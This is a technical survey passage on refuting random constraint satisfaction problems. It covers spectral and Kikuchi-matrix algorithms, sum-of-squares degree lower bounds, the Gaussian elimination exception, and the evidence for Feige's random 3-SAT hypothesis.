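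The 7/8 is the fraction of clauses that a random assignment satisfies on average. The remaining terms are seven averages, and each is an XOR problem whose random signs come from the negations in the clauses. For the three single-literal averages, the algorithm only needs to count how often each variable occurs with and without negation. The three pair averages are 2-XOR problems, which can be bounded using an n by n matrix and little more than n clauses. Only the last average is a 3-XOR problem, which needs n^1.5 clauses. If the algorithm certifies that all seven averages lie between −ε and ε, no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 + 7ε/8 of the clauses.

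Allen and colleagues generalize this. If all the averages are small, then under every assignment each of the 2^k patterns of true and false literals appears in about the same number of constraints, so no assignment satisfies many more constraints than a random one. The argument also works for constraints other than OR, so about n^(k/2) constraints, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to refute any CSP with random literals and k variables per constraint.

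Some CSPs need far fewer constraints. If no probability distribution over a constraint's satisfying patterns is uniform on every set of t positions, then n^(t/2) constraints, again up to logarithmic factors, are enough to certify that every assignment violates a constant fraction of them. For example, if each constraint requires exactly half of its 2k literals to be true, then t is 2 and roughly n constraints suffice, however large k is. For 3-SAT, t is 3. Every pattern with an odd number of true literals satisfies the clause, and in a uniformly random such pattern any two literals behave like independent fair coins, so statistics on single literals and pairs cannot reveal a contradiction.

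### The first spectral refuters

Goerdt and Krivelevich introduced the spectral approach in 2001 for random k-SAT. Their algorithm needed about n^(k/2) clauses for even k and about n^((k+1)/2) for odd k, which improved greatly on earlier results for 4-SAT but not at all for 3-SAT. Friedman and Goerdt soon reduced the number of clauses needed for 3-SAT to n^(1.5+ε) for any fixed ε > 0.

*Easily refutable subformulas of large random 3CNF formulas* (Feige and Ofek, 2007) lowered the number of clauses needed to c·n^1.5, for a large enough constant c. Its algorithm refutes most formulas with that many clauses, and looks for a contradiction in three steps.

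1. Suppose some assignment satisfies the formula. Since each literal occurs about equally often, an average of 1.5 literals per clause are true. An eigenvalue bound shows that at most about 3/4 of the clauses can have both a true and a false literal, so at least about 1/4 have three true literals. To keep the average at 1.5, almost no clause can then have exactly two. Nearly every clause therefore has an odd number of true literals.
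2. Find pairs of clauses that differ in the first literal and agree in the other two, such as (a or not b or c) and (d or not b or c). If both have an odd number of true literals, a and d must be equal.
3. Treat these equalities as edges of a graph on the 2n literals. A second eigenvalue bound shows that no assignment can make many more than half of them hold, but the first two steps imply that nearly all of them do.

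The matrices have about 2n rows instead of n², which makes the algorithm practical. Feige and Ofek used an implementation to refute a random formula with 50,000 variables and 27,335,932 clauses. That is about 2.4 times n^1.5 clauses, or 547 per variable, still far above the satisfiability threshold. The refutation is only weak, because the matched pairs make up a vanishing share of the formula as n grows, so a contradiction among them implies little about the rest.

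### Trading time for density

Below n^(k/2) constraints the eigenvalue bound becomes useless, even though the constraints still contradict one another heavily. The reason is that the inequality allows y to be any vector of the right length, whereas a real assignment gives a vector with a lot of structure, since all its n² entries are products of the same n numbers. Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm (2016), in *Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold*, exploit this structure with much larger matrices. For any δ from 0 up to 1, their algorithm strongly refutes random k-XOR and k-SAT at density

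m/n ≈ n^((k/2 − 1)(1 − δ))

in time about exp(n^δ), up to logarithmic factors in both. At δ = 0 this is the polynomial-time algorithm. As δ approaches 1, the density falls towards a constant and the running time towards that of trying every assignment. For 3-SAT with n^1.4 clauses, δ is 0.2.

Wein, El Alaoui and Moore (2019), in *The Kikuchi Hierarchy and Tensor PCA*, found a simpler matrix that achieves the same trade-off for k-XOR with even k. They derived it from the Kikuchi approximation in statistical physics. For a level ℓ of at least k/2, the Kikuchi matrix has one row and one column for each set of ℓ variables. The entry for sets S and T is b if the variables in exactly one of the two sets are those of a constraint with sign b, and 0 otherwise. For example, in 4-XOR at level 3, the sign of a constraint on {1, 2, 3, 4} is the entry for {1, 2, 9} and {3, 4, 9}.

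As before, an assignment gives a vector y, whose entry at S is now the product of all the variables in S. In the product of the entries at S and T, the shared variables appear twice and cancel, and what remains is the product of the constraint's own variables. So yᵀKy, where K is the Kikuchi matrix, again equals the sum over constraints, except that each constraint now appears many times. If d is the average number of constraints that touch a row, dividing by the number of repetitions gives

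advantage ≤ λ / (2d).

Raising the level helps because d grows faster than the cost. A random set of ℓ variables contains exactly half of a given constraint's variables with probability of order (ℓ/n)^(k/2), so d is of order m(ℓ/n)^(k/2). The matrix has about n^ℓ rows, and the matrix Bernstein inequality puts λ at around √(2dℓ ln n) or below. The certified advantage is therefore small once d is well above ℓ log n, which means

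m well above n × (n/ℓ)^(k/2 − 1) × log n.

The time is n^O(ℓ). For k = 2 the exponent k/2 − 1 is zero, so higher levels bring no gain.

The table shows the trade-off for 4-XOR with 100 variables. The last column follows from the matrix Bernstein inequality and shows how many random constraints are enough to certify, with probability 99 per cent, that no assignment satisfies more than 90 per cent of them.

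| Level ℓ | Rows in the matrix | Constraints needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 43,000 |
| 4 | 3.9 million | 11,000 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 3,000 |

The matrix A from the beginning of the section would need about 288,000 constraints for the same certificate. Level 2 needs fewer because it ignores the order of the variables and uses every way of splitting a constraint into two pairs. A matrix with 10^13 rows is too large for most purposes, though far smaller than the list of 10^30 assignments. Even at level 10, the method needs about 15 times as many constraints as are required for the 90 per cent claim to be true.

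Lower bounds for the sum-of-squares method match this trade-off up to logarithmic factors. Those factors matter more than usual, because compensating for a logarithmic loss in the number of constraints requires a higher level, and the level is in the exponent of the running time. Schmidhuber and Hastings (2026), in *The Kikuchi Hierarchy is Sharp for kXOR*, trace the loss to rows with unusually many nonzero entries. A row with q nonzero entries produces an eigenvalue of about √q by itself if its neighbouring rows have almost no other nonzero entries, and at low levels some rows have many more nonzero entries than average.

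The remedy is to scale each row down according to how full it is. Let Γ be the diagonal matrix whose entry for row S is the number of constraints touching S plus the average d, and replace K by Γ^(−1/2)KΓ^(−1/2). Hsieh, Kothari and Mohanty introduced this scaling. Schmidhuber and Hastings combine it with a sharper count of closed walks to remove the logarithmic loss entirely for every k ≥ 3, up to levels close to n. They also give a quantum algorithm for the related problem of detecting and recovering a hidden solution. When the level grows slowly, it runs in about the fourth root of the classical time.

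### How much randomness the method needs

The same scaling shows that, for even k, only the signs have to be random. *Cell-Probe Lower Bounds via Semi-Random CSP Refutation* (2025) describes the construction. Suppose an adversary chooses which variables go into each constraint, and fair coin flips then determine the signs b. The scaled matrix is a sum of one matrix per constraint, each multiplied by its own random sign. To bound the largest eigenvalue of this sum, we add up the squares of these matrices. The squares are diagonal, and a constraint that links S to T contributes 1/(Γ_S·Γ_T) in row S.

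Γ_T is at least d, and the number of constraints touching S is at most Γ_S, so the total in every row is at most 1/d, wherever the constraints were placed. With N rows, the largest eigenvalue is at most about √(2 ln N / d). The scaling loosens the final bound by only a factor of 2, because the entries of Γ add up to exactly 2dN. The result is the same trade-off as for fully random constraints.

A semirandom formula has arbitrary clause structure and random negations. In a smoothed formula, the negations are also arbitrary at first, but each is then flipped with a small probability, such as 1 per cent. Feige showed in 2007 how to weakly refute smoothed 3-SAT formulas with about n^1.5 clauses. Guruswami, Kothari and Manohar prove in *Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation* that smoothed formulas can be strongly refuted for every Boolean CSP, with the same trade-off between time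 and density as for random formulas, up to logarithmic factors.

Odd k again takes extra work because two sets of equal size can never differ in an odd number of variables, so the matrix must be built from pairs of constraints. Wein and colleagues suggested such a matrix, but Guruswami and colleagues show that its largest eigenvalue is too big even for random formulas. They delete the overloaded rows and prove that the deleted rows contribute little. For arbitrary clause structures, they first split the formula into parts in which the constraints overlap evenly enough for the deletion to work.

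They conclude that the hard cases are isolated, since a small random change to the negations of almost any dense enough formula makes it as easy to refute as a random one. They also attribute the difficulty of worst-case formulas to the negations, since the change has this effect even when the clause structure is arbitrarily bad.

Anderson, Manohar and Xu (2026), in *Certifiable Near-Optimality*, get a similar result with the roles reversed, where the clause structure is random and an adversary who has seen it chooses the negations. The adversary can make the formula satisfiable, so a refutation may not exist. Their algorithm instead runs in time n^O(ℓ) and returns an assignment and a certified upper bound on the formula's value, with the assignment coming within about 1/√ℓ of that bound. It needs essentially as many constraints as for random formulas. If the adversary may also replace a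 fraction δ of the constraints, the gap grows only to order δ. They interpret this to mean that worst-case hardness requires the clause structure and the negations to be jointly adversarial, because randomness in either one makes the problem much easier.

The guarantee also suits auditing. An auditor learns nothing when a refutation algorithm returns no answer, but a near-optimal assignment with a matching bound shows how bad the worst case is, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

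### Problems without negations

Many natural problems have no negations to randomize. In graph colouring, every constraint requires two neighbours to have different colours. The methods so far rely on random signs to make the matrix entries average to zero, and Allen and colleagues left the case without random signs open in 2015. *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals* (Chan, d'Orsi and Xu, 2026) settled it using a different symmetry, namely that every group of k variables is equally likely to receive a constraint.

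Chan and colleagues' condition replaces uniform patterns with independent ones. A CSP resists at level t if there is a single distribution over values such that every constraint has a random satisfying pattern in which any t variables look like independent draws from that distribution. If no such distribution exists, about n^(t/2) constraints suffice for strong refutation. Colouring already fails the condition at t = 2, because two independent draws from the same set of colours sometimes coincide, which an edge forbids. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore certify that a random graph with Cn edges cannot be coloured with a given number of colours, if the constant C is large enough. Chan and colleagues also use new Kikuchi matrices to obtain the full trade-off between time, density and the strength of the bound.

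Yu extends the method to ordering CSPs, where a solution is a ranking of n items and each constraint concerns the relative order of k items. Once the number of constraints exceeds about n^(d/2)/ε², Yu's algorithm certifies that no ranking beats a random one by more than ε. It runs in polynomial time, whereas trying every ranking would take time of order n!. The quantity d is the coordinate degree of the constraint, roughly the number of items whose positions must be considered jointly to express it.

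### Random quantum 3-SAT

None of these results lowers the n^1.5 for ordinary 3-SAT, but Chan and Xu found an algorithm for quantum 3-SAT that works at every sufficiently large constant density. In quantum 3-SAT, the variables are qubits, and the joint state of three qubits is a vector in an eight-dimensional space. An ordinary clause forbids one of eight settings, which correspond to eight fixed perpendicular directions in that space, while a random quantum clause forbids a direction chosen uniformly from all directions. The algorithm is classical, runs in polynomial time, and certifies that every state violates at least a constant fraction of the clauses on average. This disproves the quantum analogue of Feige's hypothesis.

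Chan and Xu first show that a state satisfying nearly all the constraints would have to look uniform on pairs of qubits within a typical constraint. The same kind of uniformity makes random 3-SAT hard to refute. They then consider bow-ties, which are pairs of constraints that share exactly one qubit. If the forbidden directions are close to products of single-qubit directions, and the two constraints have clearly different directions on the shared qubit, no state that looks uniform on pairs can come close to satisfying both. A constant fraction of random constraints are close enough to this form, so the number of usable bow-ties in a random instance is proportional to m, and their violations add up.

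The argument depends on quantum constraints that do not commute, whereas ordinary clauses always commute. Two ordinary clauses that share one variable never conflict in this way. Suppose each clause's literals are assigned uniformly at random among the patterns with an odd number of true literals. Every such pattern satisfies its clause, and the shared variable is true with probability 1/2 in both clauses, so the two distributions agree on it.

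## The sum-of-squares method and where it stops

The eigenvalue algorithms of the previous section all prove that some polynomial in variables of value +1 or −1 never exceeds a certain number. The sum-of-squares method (SoS) searches a much larger family of proofs of such bounds. To prove that P(x) ≤ c for every assignment x, it writes c − P(x) as a sum of squares of polynomials, using x_i² = 1 to simplify. This proves the bound because the square of a real number is never negative. The proof has degree d if no square in it has degree above d.

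Take three variables and require each pair of them to differ. No assignment meets all three constraints, because two of any three ±1 values agree, and the best assignments meet two. The number of constraints that hold is

N = (1 − x₁x₂)/2 + (1 − x₂x₃)/2 + (1 − x₁x₃)/2.

A complete SoS proof of degree 2 is the identity

9/4 − N = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² / 4.

To check it, expand the square, which gives 3 + 2(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃) because each x_i² is 1. The right side is never negative, so N is at most 9/4 and the three constraints cannot all hold. The true maximum of 2 needs degree 4:

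2 − N = (1 + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃)² / 8.

This one uses the simplification x₁x₂ · x₂x₃ = x₁x₃ and its two siblings.

SoS can also refute a system of equations s_i(x) = 0 directly by writing −1 as a sum of multiples of the s_i plus a sum of squares, with every term of degree at most d. At a solution, the multiples would be 0 and the sum of squares would be at least 0, so their total could not be −1.

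### Fake averages

To show that degree 2 cannot prove a bound below 9/4 in the example, we write down a table that gives each single variable the average 0 and each product of two different variables the average −1/2. Any one pair can have this average, since two coins that differ three times out of four do. All three pairs cannot have it together, because the average number of differing pairs would then be 9/4, and no assignment has more than two.

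Yet no degree-2 proof can expose the table. The square of a polynomial a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ has the average

a₀² + [(a₁ − a₂)² + (a₂ − a₃)² + (a₁ − a₃)²] / 2

under it, which is never negative. If a degree-2 proof of N ≤ c existed for some c below 9/4, we could average both sides of its identity. The left side would be c − 9/4, which is negative, and the right side would not be. At degree 4 the table fails, because the square in the second proof above would have the average −2.

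Such a table is called a pseudo-expectation of degree d. It is a linear map Ẽ that assigns a number to every polynomial of degree at most d, with Ẽ[1] = 1 and Ẽ[q²] ≥ 0 for every q of degree at most d/2. It satisfies an equation s = 0 if Ẽ[f·s] = 0 for every multiple f·s of degree at most d. The averages of a real distribution over solutions always meet these conditions, but a table may also meet them when no solutions exist. If a table meets them, SoS has no refutation of degree d, by the same averaging argument as in the example. Proving a lower bound for SoS therefore means building such a table. The tables become more constrained as d grows, and Kothari and colleagues note that at degree 2n every table for n Boolean variables comes from a real distribution.

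### What degree d costs and what it buys

Every sum of squares of degree d has the form vᵀQv, where v lists the monomials of degree up to d/2 and Q is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. Finding a proof means finding a suitable Q. This is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem that computers solve efficiently relative to its size, but the program quickly becomes too large as d grows. With 1,000 variables, Q has about 500,000 rows at degree 4 and 167 million at degree 6. With n variables, the search generally takes time n^O(d), provided that some proof of that degree has coefficients of reasonable length, a condition noted by Raghavendra and colleagues.

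SoS includes the eigenvalue method. In the 4-XOR certificate of the previous section, the matrix λI − A factors as MᵀM, and the vector y contains the products x_i·x_j. So yᵀ(λI − A)y is the sum of the squares of the entries of My, which are quadratic polynomials. The eigenvalue certificate is therefore an SoS proof of degree 4. In the same way, a Kikuchi matrix of level ℓ gives an SoS proof of degree 2ℓ.

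SoS also contains the best-known families of convex relaxations, which replace the true set of solutions with a larger set that is easier to optimize over. These include the Sherali–Adams and Lovász–Schrijver hierarchies and, at the lowest level, the Goemans–Williamson relaxation for splitting a graph to cut as many edges as possible. According to *Lecture 8* (Gupta and Huang, 2025), Sherali–Adams can reproduce any resolution refutation with only polynomial growth in length, SoS can do the same for Sherali–Adams, and Frege systems can do the same for SoS. Lee, Raghavendra and Steurer proved that, for CSPs, constant-degree SoS approximates the optimum at least as well as any family of semidefinite relaxations of polynomial size, including families not yet discovered.

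SoS has also solved several CSP instances that researchers had proposed as hard, so when it fails on random formulas, many other algorithms fail too.

### A table for random parity equations

Grigoriev's *Linear lower bound on degrees of Positivstellensatz calculus proofs for the parity* (2001) showed that SoS needs degree proportional to n to refute parity equations whose variables are spread out well enough. Schoenebeck rediscovered the argument in 2008 and applied it to random k-XOR and k-SAT in *Linear Level Lasserre Lower Bounds for Certain k-CSPs*. By Schoenebeck's bounds, almost every random 3-XOR instance with 3,467 equations per variable has no assignment that satisfies more than 51 per cent of the equations, yet SoS of degree αn, for some constant α > 0, cannot prove that even one equation fails.

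The proof builds a table that satisfies every equation. In *SOS Lecture 3*, Barak motivates the table by imagining an observer with limited computing time who knows only the short consequences of the equations. The table should be as random as that knowledge allows. The construction for degree d is as follows.

1. For each equation x_i·x_j·x_k = b, set the average of x_i·x_j·x_k to b.
2. Whenever two products of at most d variables have averages of ±1, multiply them and cancel the repeated variables. If at most d variables remain, give the result the product of the two averages. From x₁x₂x₃ = 1 and x₁x₄x₅ = −1, for example, we get x₂x₃x₄x₅ = −1.
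3. When no new products appear, set the average of every remaining product to 0.

The process could fail if step 2 gave the same product both +1 and −1. Expansion, the property behind the resolution bounds, rules this out. Suppose every set of s equations, for s up to 5d, contains at least 1.7s distinct variables. Variables occur 3s times in these equations. A variable that cancels occurs at least twice, so if u variables remain, then 3s ≥ u + 2(1.7s − u), which gives u ≥ 0.4s. A product of at most d variables that comes from at most 5d equations therefore comes from at most 2.5d.

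Each use of step 2 merges two earlier groups of equations, so the first group larger than 2.5d would have at most 5d members. Its product would have more than d variables, and step 2 would have discarded it. So every recorded product comes from at most 2.5d equations. If one product had two conflicting values, merging their two groups would leave between 1 and 5d equations in which every variable cancels, contradicting u ≥ 0.4s. At constant density, a random instance has this expansion for sets of up to a constant fraction of n equations, so d can be of order n.

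It remains to check that no square has a negative average. Call two products of at most d/2 variables related if their product has the average +1 or −1. Step 2 makes this an equivalence relation. Now split a polynomial q into parts q₁, q₂ and so on, one for each class. Products from different classes have average 0 when multiplied, so Ẽ[q²] is the sum of the Ẽ[q_i²]. Within a class, fix one member R. Every other member S equals R times a known sign, as far as the table is concerned, so

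Ẽ[q_i²] = (sum of a_S · Ẽ[x_S·x_R])²,

where x_S is the product of the variables in S and a_S is its coefficient. The right side is the square of a number, and the table passes.

The argument extends to 3-SAT by replacing each clause with the equation requiring an odd number of its three literals to be true. Any pattern that satisfies the equation satisfies the clause, so the table for the equations is also a table for the clauses. SoS of degree proportional to n therefore cannot refute random 3-SAT at large constant density.

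The slides of *Lecture 8*, on SoS lower bounds for 3-XOR, estimate how the required degree falls as equations accumulate. Consider a contradiction on D variables that uses each variable twice, and so consists of 2D/3 equations. There are at most (en/D)^D ways to choose the variables and at most D² ways to complete each equation, and any particular equation appears in the instance with probability of about m/n³. Multiplying these gives an expected number of contradictions of at most

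(e³m²D / n³)^(D/3).

This stays tiny until D reaches the order of n³/m², which is n/Δ² for density Δ. No short contradictions exist below that size, so the table remains valid up to roughly that degree.

### From formulas to other problems

Tables carry over to problems that encode a formula locally. Schoenebeck proves that if each variable of a new problem is a function of at most k variables of the old one, the old table yields averages for the new problem at about 1/k of the degree. This applies to vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. The graph has four vertices for each equation, one for each pattern that satisfies it, and an edge between any two patterns that contradict each other. The smallest cover contains almost 7/8 of the vertices, but SoS of degree proportional to n cannot rule out a cover with 3/4 of them.

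The same substitution works for Wurm's network from the first section, with inputs of 0 or 1. Every hidden node depends on at most three inputs, so the table for a 3-SAT formula gives averages for all the node values, and under that table the output is exactly m. SoS applied to the network's equations would need degree proportional to n to certify that the output stays below m. This result applies to networks built from random formulas, not to a distribution of trained networks.

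### The property of a constraint that decides

For a single equation x₁x₂x₃ = 1, the table assigns an average of 1 to the product of all three variables and an average of 0 to each variable and each product of two. These are the true averages when one of the four satisfying assignments is chosen uniformly at random. Any two of the variables then look like independent fair coins, even though together they determine the third. Kothari and colleagues proved that, for every type of constraint, this kind of apparent independence determines where the sum-of-squares method stops working.

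A distribution over patterns is t-wise uniform if any t positions in it behave like t independent fair coins. As in the previous section, let t be the smallest number for which the satisfying patterns support no such distribution. Suppose t is at least 3 and the literals are random. Then, with high probability, SoS cannot refute a random instance of density Δ, even weakly, unless its degree is at least of order

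n / (Δ^(2/(t−2)) × log Δ).

The constant depends on the type of constraint. The algorithms of Allen and colleagues and of Raghavendra and colleagues show that this degree also suffices, up to logarithmic factors. (Kothari and colleagues also state the theorem in terms of the largest t that the constraint does support, which is one less, and the exponent then reads 2/(t−1).)

For 3-SAT, t is 3, because a 3-wise uniform distribution on three positions includes all eight patterns, and the clause forbids one. The required degree is about n/Δ². At the spectral threshold, m = n^1.5, the density Δ is √n, so n/Δ² is about 1 and constant degree is enough. For k-SAT and k-XOR, t is k by the same reasoning, and the degree becomes constant at n^(k/2) constraints.

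A counting argument explains why n^(t/2) is the turning point. A constraint that shares fewer than t variables with its neighbours has no effect on them, because those variables look like fair coins whatever the constraint is. Trouble needs a cluster in which each constraint shares at least t of its variables. Suppose a cluster has c constraints, each sharing exactly t variables, and each shared variable lies in two of them. It uses tc/2 shared variables. There are about m^c × n^(tc/2) ways to choose the constraints and variables, and the required connections occur with probability of about n^(−tc), so the expected number of such clusters is about

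(m / n^(t/2))^c.

Below n^(t/2) constraints, small clusters of this kind hardly ever occur.

Proving this took more work than for XOR, because there are no equations to multiply. Kothari and colleagues give each small set of variables a probability distribution, built from all the nearby constraints that could influence it. To show that squares of polynomials still have nonnegative averages, they use the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each monomial the part that is correlated with earlier ones. In the equations x₀·x_i·y_i = b_i, for example, the products x₁y₁ and x₂y₂ are correlated because both depend on x₀. Subtracting b₁x₀ from the first and b₂x₀ from the second removes the correlation. If each corrected polynomial involves few variables, an actual probability distribution covers them, so its square has a nonnegative average. A corrected polynomial with many variables would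 require a denser cluster of constraints than the random instance contains.

### How strong a bound each degree can prove

The theorem also covers how strong a refutation can be. In 1-in-3-SAT, each constraint requires exactly one of three literals to be true. Three of the eight patterns satisfy this, so the value of a dense random instance is only slightly above 3/8. No pairwise uniform distribution is supported on those three patterns alone, but the uniform distribution on the four patterns with an odd number of true literals comes close, since three of the four have exactly one true literal. Low-degree SoS can therefore prove an upper bound of about 3/4 on the value, but not a much better one. The last column of the table omits logarithmic factors.

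| Constraints m | Best bound that constant degree certifies | Degree at which the bound drops to about 3/8 |
|---|---|---|
| n × a power of log n | 3/4 | n |
| n^1.1 | 3/4 | n^0.8 |
| n^1.2 | 3/4 | n^0.6 |
| n^1.49 | 3/4 | n^0.02 |
| n^1.5 × a power of log n | 3/8 | constant |

The bound drops from 3/4 to 3/8 with no intermediate steps. An auditor who raised the degree gradually would see no appreciable improvement for most of the range and then get nearly the exact value. For ordinary 3-SAT, the last column is the same, and the bound drops from 1 to about 7/8.

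The theorem of Lee, Raghavendra and Steurer extends the result beyond SoS to any polynomial-size family of semidefinite relaxations for a CSP, provided the family is fixed before the random instance is drawn. Below about n^(t/2) constraints, these relaxations also fail, with high probability, to rule out that all the constraints can be satisfied. Chan and colleagues have since proved the same lower bound on the degree for CSPs without random negations, using their condition of t-wise independence instead of uniformity.

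### The exception: Gaussian elimination

Gaussian elimination refutes a random 3-XOR instance with n variables and 2n equations in about n³ steps, but SoS needs degree proportional to n and hence exponential time. Elimination adds equations together and can store an intermediate equation compactly even if it contains half of the variables. SoS represents a parity of w variables as a monomial of degree w, so a proof that passes through long parities has high degree.

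Elimination, however, tests only for an exact solution. If someone flips the right-hand sides of a random 1 per cent of the equations in a satisfiable system, elimination returns "inconsistent", just as it does for a fully random system.

At constant density, combining separate contradictions does not give a strong refutation. A contradiction among L equations shows that at least one of them fails, so small disjoint contradictions would add up to a strong refutation if there were enough of them. But by the expansion argument above, every contradictory group contains at least cn equations for some constant c. The Δn equations therefore contain at most Δ/c disjoint groups, which prove only a constant number of violations however large n is.

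Nobody knows an efficient way around this. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard, in the worst case, to distinguish systems in which some assignment satisfies a 1 − ε fraction of the equations from those in which none satisfies more than 1/2 + ε. For random systems with a hidden solution and noise, the task is closely related to learning parity with noise, and Raghavendra and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm for it below the spectral threshold.

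Barak uses the same fact to explain why SoS does not capture elimination. SoS works with continuous quantities and hardly distinguishes an assignment that satisfies every equation from one that satisfies almost every equation. If it could separate perfectly satisfiable systems from those with value near 1/2, it could also separate nearly satisfiable systems from those with value near 1/2, which is NP-hard. *Lecture 8* gives the same explanation but adds that elimination is still an algorithm SoS does not capture.

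Random 3-SAT shows why the exception matters less than it might. At large constant density, the easy bounds on single literals and pairs from the previous section imply that a satisfying assignment would make an odd number of literals true in nearly every clause. If this held for every clause, Gaussian elimination would refute random 3-SAT at constant density, and Feige's hypothesis would be false. But the few clauses with exactly two true literals add enough noise to the parity equations to make Gaussian elimination fail.

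An SoS lower bound is good evidence of hardness for claims that would survive small changes to the instance, such as "every assignment violates at least 1 per cent of the constraints", because the known algebraic shortcut does not work for them. It is weaker evidence for claims about exact satisfiability, where one should first look for equations that hold exactly and that some other method could solve.

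The bounds also assume a standard encoding of the problem as polynomials. Barak points out that if we allowed any encoding computable in polynomial time, SoS could simulate every polynomial-time algorithm, because linear programming alone can do so.

Researchers have tried to combine SoS with elimination. Grigoriev, Hirsch and Pasechnik defined a proof system that uses the rules of SoS but counts a polynomial's degree after simplification, which lets it exploit the kind of cancellations elimination uses. Barak knows of very few lower bounds for this system, and of no algorithm that combines SoS and elimination in a natural way. More recent work studies relaxations that pair a semidefinite program with linear equations over the integers, and Chan and colleagues prove versions of their lower bound for several of these relaxations.

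## How far to trust the conjecture that refutation is hard

The lower bounds for resolution and sum of squares do not rule out a polynomial-time refuter that works in some other way. Theorists who need to assume that no such refuter exists usually rely on a hypothesis that Uriel Feige proposed in two forms in 2002. Both forms concern random 3-SAT formulas with n variables and Δn clauses, where Δ is an arbitrarily large constant.

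- **Satisfiable form:** no polynomial-time algorithm answers "unsatisfiable" on most of these formulas while never giving that answer on a satisfiable formula.
- **Nearly satisfiable form:** for every ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm answers "unsatisfiable" on most of these formulas while never giving that answer on a formula in which some assignment satisfies at least a 1 − ε fraction of the clauses.

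The first form rules out weak refutation and the second rules out strong refutation. Every strong refuter is also a weak one, so the first form implies the second, which makes the second the weaker and safer assumption. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, prefers the second form because it also makes sense for other constraints, such as XOR. The first form is false for 3-XOR, since Gaussian elimination refutes most instances.

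Only the satisfiable form of the conjecture implies that an auditor of Wurm's network would find it hard to obtain certificates of absence. The nearly satisfiable form leaves such certificates possible and rules out only proofs with a margin.

### What follows from the hypothesis

Feige wanted to show that certain optimization problems are hard even to approximate. He started from the number of clauses in which an assignment makes all three literals true. In a random formula of large density, no assignment does this for much more than 1/8 of the clauses.

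Suppose, however, that some assignment satisfies nearly all the clauses of a formula. By the first step of Feige and Ofek's algorithm, nearly 1/4 of all clauses must be entirely true if the formula passes two quick checks on its literal counts and eigenvalues. An algorithm that could also certify that fewer than, say, 1/5 of the clauses can be entirely true would strongly refute the formula. Under Feige's hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm therefore reliably separates 1/8 from 1/4.

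This gap carries over to graphs. The graph has one vertex for each clause on the left and another on the right, and an edge joins a left clause to a right clause unless one contains the negation of a literal in the other. If an assignment makes every literal true in m/4 clauses, all the left copies of these clauses are joined to all the right copies, forming a bipartite clique.

A random formula has no balanced clique nearly that large. If the left side of a clique uses both x and "not x", the right side can use neither. So if the left side uses a fraction a of all literals and the right side uses a fraction b, then a + b is at most 1. Only about a³m clauses use just the left side's literals, and about b³m use just the right side's. The smaller fraction is at most 1/2, so the smaller side has at most about m/8 clauses. Finding the largest balanced bipartite clique to within a factor below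 2 is therefore hard if Feige's hypothesis holds.

Feige derived similar results for dense subgraph, which asks for the k vertices with the most edges among them, and minimum bisection, which asks for the split of a graph into equal halves that cuts the fewest edges. The hypothesis implies that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates either problem to within every constant factor above 1. Nobody had shown this for either problem under P ≠ NP. In 2004 Subhash Khot reached the same conclusion for all three problems from the worst-case assumption that some problems in NP have no randomized algorithms with running time 2^(n^ε) for arbitrarily small ε.

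### Equations, higher densities and a version that failed

Michael Alekhnovich proposed related conjectures about linear equations in 2003. One of them is, in essence, that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish between two kinds of systems of random three-variable parity equations. In the first kind, the right-hand sides agree with a hidden assignment, except for a small random fraction that are flipped. In the second, the right-hand sides are all random.

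This conjecture implies the nearly satisfiable form of Feige's hypothesis. A parity equation on three variables forbids four of their eight settings. The reduction replaces each equation with a clause that forbids one of those four, chosen at random. Fully random equations become a random 3-SAT formula. If the system has a hidden assignment, that assignment satisfies every clause except those made from about a quarter of the flipped equations. A strong refuter would output "unsatisfiable" on most random formulas and never on the nearly satisfiable ones, so it would distinguish the two kinds of system. Alekhnovich, and later Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson, used assumptions of this type to build public-key encryption.

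Other versions extend the hypothesis to more clauses. In a common version for 3-SAT, no polynomial-time algorithm can refute random formulas with up to n^(1.5−δ) clauses, for any δ > 0. The known algorithms and the SoS bounds meet at about n^1.5 clauses. Extra clauses make refutation easier, so these versions are stronger assumptions than Feige's.

Barak, Kindler and Steurer generalized the hypothesis to all CSPs at large constant density. If they are right, the Goemans–Williamson relaxation already gives the best bound that a polynomial-time algorithm can certify. Barak suggests that each type of constraint may then have a sharp limit β. Certifying a bound slightly above β would take polynomial time, while certifying one slightly below it would take nearly exponential time, 2^(n^(1−o(1))).

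One generalization of the conjecture turned out to be false. In work on the hardness of learning, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz assumed, roughly, that for any fixed d, a random CSP with n^d constraints is hard to refute if making a constraint false requires fixing enough of its variables. They supported the assumption with lower bounds for resolution.

Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer disproved this assumption in 2015 with their spectral algorithm. Violating the constraint that exactly half of 2k literals are true requires fixing at least k + 1 variables, so under the assumption refutation should become harder as k grows. But as noted earlier, roughly n constraints are enough for refutation at every k. Resolution cannot exploit the simple statistics of pairs of literals that show these formulas to be unsatisfiable, so its failure was weak evidence about other algorithms.

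### The evidence as it stood in 2012

Barak imagines the simplest world in which Feige's hypothesis is true and the simplest in which it is false, then compares both with what theorists already know. In 2012 he had several observations in favour of the hypothesis.

A polynomial-time algorithm that always found an assignment satisfying at least 0.88 times the largest possible number of clauses in a 3SAT formula would disprove the conjecture that refutation is hard. On a satisfiable formula, it would satisfy at least 88 per cent of the clauses. In a dense random formula, no assignment satisfies much more than 87.5 per cent, so the algorithm would fall short of 88 per cent and thereby prove the formula unsatisfiable. But Håstad showed that no such algorithm exists if P ≠ NP.

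Barak also counts it in the hypothesis's favour that Khot's 2004 results confirmed predictions Feige had made from it. However, all this evidence concerns worst cases, and random formulas could still be much easier. Barak adds that theorists believed many of these problems to be hard even for algorithms running in time 2^o(n), or perhaps 2^(n^(1−c)) for some constant c > 0, in which case the hard instances could not be too rare.

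Two pieces of evidence bear most directly on random formulas. Sum-of-squares (SoS), the most natural candidate for a refutation algorithm, fails to refute them. Refuting them is also linked to learning parity with noise, a problem researchers have long studied without finding an efficient algorithm.

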